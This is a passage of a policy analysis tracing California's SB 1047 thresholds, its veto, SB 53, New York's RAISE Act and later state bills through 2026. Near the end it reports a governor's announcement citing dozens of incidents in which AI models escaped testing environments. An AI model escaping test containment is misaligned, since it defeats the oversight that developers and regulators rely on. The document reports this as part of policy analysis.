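The $10 million minimum mattered most to small companies. Only the cost of the computation used for fine-tuning counted toward it, and no agency could change it. The next table shows what would have happened to three fine-tuned models if the regulator had lowered the fine-tuning threshold to 5×10^23 FLOP. The costs again assume $2 per chip-hour.

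| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Cost | At the initial threshold | Lowered threshold, July text | Lowered threshold, final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.4 million | No duties | Full duties | No duties |
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | No duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| 3×10^25 FLOP | $42 million | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

This closed the gap for the startup in the earlier example and for nearly every company like it. The agency could still have reached companies that spent between $10 million and $42 million on fine-tuning, which might have included some well-funded startups. Cheaper computing would have helped them, because at $0.70 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $5 million, which is below the minimum.

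The amendments also addressed a problem specific to open-source models, which several parties may fine-tune before a startup downloads them. Calvin explained that a person would become a developer only by doing the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves, so nobody would take on duties because of computation others had done.

The final text also put the $10 million condition into the definition of a covered model derivative. Read literally, this excluded many cheaper fine-tunes, so the original developer might not have been responsible for them either. This was probably a drafting mistake, though it would have suited open-source developers.

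The final text told the agency to set thresholds for models posing "significant risk", whereas the earlier text required the Division to target those posing the "greatest risk". This gave the regulator more room, because many more models could meet the new description. The looser wording mattered less than it would have in July, because there were fixed minimum costs for both new and fine-tuned models, but it would have made a lower fine-tuning threshold easier to defend in court.

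The Board, expanded from five members to nine, partly answered complaints about unchecked discretion, because no regulation or guidance could now take effect without its approval. It gained seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and kept one each for industry and the open-source community. Members could not have a financial interest in a company that the Board regulated, which would have ruled out many venture capitalists. The expansion did little to address the concerns of critics like Jeffries, who objected to unelected officials moving the threshold.

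Several of a16z's other complaints no longer applied. The bill dropped the open-source committee and the jury instructions along with the Division, and the Attorney General could now seek a civil penalty from a developer only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Those penalties would go to a law enforcement fund rather than to the agency that set the thresholds. The agency could still write guidance containing more specific requirements, and developers had to consider it, so Ramaswamy's point about courts and official advice still applied.

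The binding audit rules raised a new concern, and Anthropic remained uneasy about them even after the Division was removed from the bill. Auditors would have had strong reason to apply the rules strictly, because they faced a fine for deliberately or recklessly breaking them. By deciding what auditors must check, the agency might have indirectly influenced how developers ran their safety programmes. The final text limited this power by requiring the rules to serve the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of audits and to be consistent with federal guidance. Audits were due to begin in January 2026, but the agency had until January 2027 to issue the rules.

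None of this could have brought a small company under the law, since only developers of covered models needed audits. Anthropic was concerned about how closely the state would supervise the largest developers, but it still told Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30–9 the next day, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

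## September 2024 to December 2026: the veto and the laws that followed

### The last appeals for a veto

Once the Division was gone from the bill, investors who still wanted a veto said little about regulators. In a *Request for Veto* dated 12 September 2024, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) told Newsom that regulatory uncertainty, compliance costs and liability would push AI investment out of California, and that it wanted consistent national rules. The letter did not mention the Government Operations Agency or the Board of Frontier Models, which would have controlled the compute thresholds under the amended bill.

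An *Open Letter* from the same month listed 228 signatories, at least four of them twice. The signatories included many startup founders, the computer scientists Ion Stoica and Yann LeCun, and two a16z partners. The letter repeated a16z's earlier prediction about open-source development, investment and small business, partly in the same words.

Some signatories added their own, more specific messages. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that developers would have to guess what a court would consider reasonable care. He said the safest course would be to copy everyone else, and safety practices would stop improving. Danielle Fong, who runs an energy company, criticized the bill's audits, arguing that outside certification wouldn't work because nobody can simulate everything a model might do. Most of the other messages were about open-source models, competitiveness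 or leaving the state.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill covered "only" the most expensive and largest models and so might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. The investors had feared that the law would spread to smaller developers, whereas Newsom objected that it left their models out.

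Newsom shared Casado's doubt that the amount of computation used to train a model indicates how dangerous it is. He also thought the bill was too broad in applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted the law to consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. A law built on those criteria could easily have covered more startups than SB 1047. For example, a small company selling medical software might meet all three without training a model.

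In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz argued that a law limiting how people use AI would act too late. If developers are allowed to build unsafe systems, he wrote, nobody can enforce limits on what users do with them.

Newsom came closest to the investors' arguments when he warned against curtailing innovation. He mentioned the Board only to describe it, and he did not mention startups, open-source models, liability or perjury. He also wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", which did not support one association's request for national consistency. A veto message is a public justification, so the lobbying may have influenced him more than the message suggests.

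In December, Casado said at a Fortune conference that holding developers liable was "maybe" worth doing for AI but would break with 30 to 40 years of policy, Brice reported. He hoped academics and technologists would inform lawmakers in future, and was "cautiously optimistic" about the incoming federal government.

### SB 53 and the power to change the thresholds

Researchers shaped California's next bill. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and Wiener based SB 53 on its June 2025 report. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

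The new law created no regulator. Developers report critical safety incidents to the existing Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the Attorney General enforces the law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the parts of SB 1047 that Wiener left out, including the shutdown requirement, the duties before training, the yearly audits and the fines based on the cost of computation.

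An earlier draft of SB 53 nearly revived the dispute of 2024 by letting the Attorney General issue regulations adjusting which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, and only the Legislature can make them. Legislators also dropped audits that would have started in 2030. Anthropic supported the amended bill, but the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group whose policy director had signed the open letter against SB 1047, remained opposed.

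The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. There is no cost threshold. A developer's duties depend instead on its revenue, counted together with that of its affiliates:

- A developer with $500 million a year or less must report incidents and publish a short notice with each new frontier model, giving such details as its release date, languages and intended uses.
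- A developer with more than $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

Neither may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That exemption addresses much of Ramaswamy's worry about officers having to swear to predictions.

SB 53 also closed the gap over fine-tuning. It has no separate, lower threshold for fine-tuned models, and a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP of its own computation. On the most natural reading, the startup in the earlier example, which fine-tuned someone else's model with 10^24 FLOP, has no duties, and no agency can change that.

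Dropping the cost threshold was less welcome for small companies, because SB 53 covers the $49 million model from the earlier example, which SB 1047 would have exempted. Midha's 2024 warning that progress would widen the law's reach was wrong about SB 1047 but fits SB 53 better. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), called this widening "scope creep" and described the yearly review as the law's answer to it. But the review produces only advice, so if the Legislature does nothing, the law will cover more models as computing gets cheaper. SB 53 gives no agency the power to change the threshold, which protects developers from a regulator that might lower it but also prevents a regulator from raising it.

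A fixed compute threshold can also fail to cover dangerous models. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law's limited scope but points out that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model 32 months later with 2.5×10^25 FLOP and stay outside the law, which would still apply to older, less efficient models.

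The Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Those criteria address the kind of uncertainty Midha and Casado criticized in the $100 million test. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed.

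The Legislature left open the possibility of further rules for smaller developers. It found in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### New York's regulator

New York did create an AI regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets up an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers.

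The amendments copied California's thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers. Universities are exempt when they do academic research.

| | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
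|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP; 3×10^25 for fine-tuning | 10^26 FLOP, including the developer's own fine-tuning | Same as SB 53 |
| Financial test | $100 million of computation; $10 million for fine-tuning | None for coverage; most duties start above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Who can change the compute threshold | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval | Legislature | Legislature |
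| Agency power to make binding rules | Thresholds and audits | Recognising equivalent federal reporting rules | Any rules needed to implement the law |
| Fees for the regulator | None | None | Large developers share its costs |
| Maximum penalty in court | 10 percent of the cost of computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

As SB 1047 stood in July 2024, the Division could have changed the thresholds but could only have advised developers on how to meet their duties. New York's office can write binding rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", but it cannot change whom the law covers. The rulemaking clause is not limited to large developers, so a company with a very large model and little revenue could face more paperwork than the statute now requires.

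Large developers may not develop or deploy a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs. After a hearing, the office itself can fine them $1,000 for each day a filing is missing. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither earlier versions of the bill nor California's law included the charge for the office's costs. The charge lets the office pay for its own growth, which is part of what Ball and Cowen worried about, but the office cannot increase the number of companies that pay.

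In May 2026, months before the law was due to take effect, its Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, introduced a bill that would have the office set minimum standards for large developers' safety frameworks. The bill would give the office more power but would not extend its authority to smaller companies. It went to committee, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026).

### How many models exceed the threshold

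SB 1047 would have covered no existing models in August 2024, when Ramaswamy predicted that the number of covered models would grow rapidly. By October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models met the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. They expected other major labs to cross it soon.

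The number has probably grown a lot since. An article on the legal site JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, which suggests a count between a few and 30 at the end of 2026. The growth rate Ramaswamy used also suggests an increase. If the largest training runs used 3×10^25 FLOP in August 2024 and grew 4.1-fold a year, they would have reached about 8×10^26 by December 2026, well past the threshold.

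Thirty models could come from fewer than 30 companies, because one lab can release several. Of the two developers named in October 2025, OpenAI was not a startup. xAI, founded in 2023, was a startup in the investors' sense of a young company with venture backing, but hardly in the ordinary sense. Its founder, Elon Musk, had supported SB 1047. The latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' parameters, were below the threshold. So the early evidence does not show the law reaching small startups or the best-known open-source developers, though that may have changed for the open-source developers after a year of growth.

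These counts do not account for SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold. With the chip from the earlier example, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs less than $100 million once the rent falls below $1.44 an hour, but for a run five times as large, the rent must fall below about $0.29. The biggest labs' largest models would therefore probably have exceeded both the compute and cost thresholds. Many of the 200 models projected for 2030 might exceed only the compute threshold, so SB 1047 would not have covered them. SB 53 does, but if their developers earn $500 million or less, it requires little beyond a short notice and incident reports.

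### Federal preemption and new powers for California

The NVCA asked for national consistency in 2024, and this has since become a federal policy aim. An executive order by President Trump directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine expected the California and New York laws to be prime targets. Trump's later policy framework calls on Congress to override such laws with federal law.

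In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the main state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The plan would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal body. Investors would get uniform rules, but those rules would be close to California's. Illinois had joined California and New York by October, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

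California has meanwhile moved towards a much stronger regulator than the one it dropped. On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations from the Government Operations Agency, which would have inherited the Division's powers. They call for state standards that "all AI companies must follow", independent testing during training and after release, and state authority to order a dangerous model shut down and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments. Taken literally, standards for all AI companies would cover far more small developers than SB 1047 could have, but these are recommendations, and the Legislature would have to decide which companies to include.

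Lawmakers introduced the first bills on 7 December. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. According to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026), the Assure Act would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies.

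The Keeping Human Control of AI Act would revive the idea of letting an agency adjust the numbers in an AI law. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest labs may use for self-improving AI, and that the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter. The Division would have reset its thresholds only once a year. Those thresholds would have determined which developers the law covered, whereas the new caps would restrict what the five fastest-moving labs could do.
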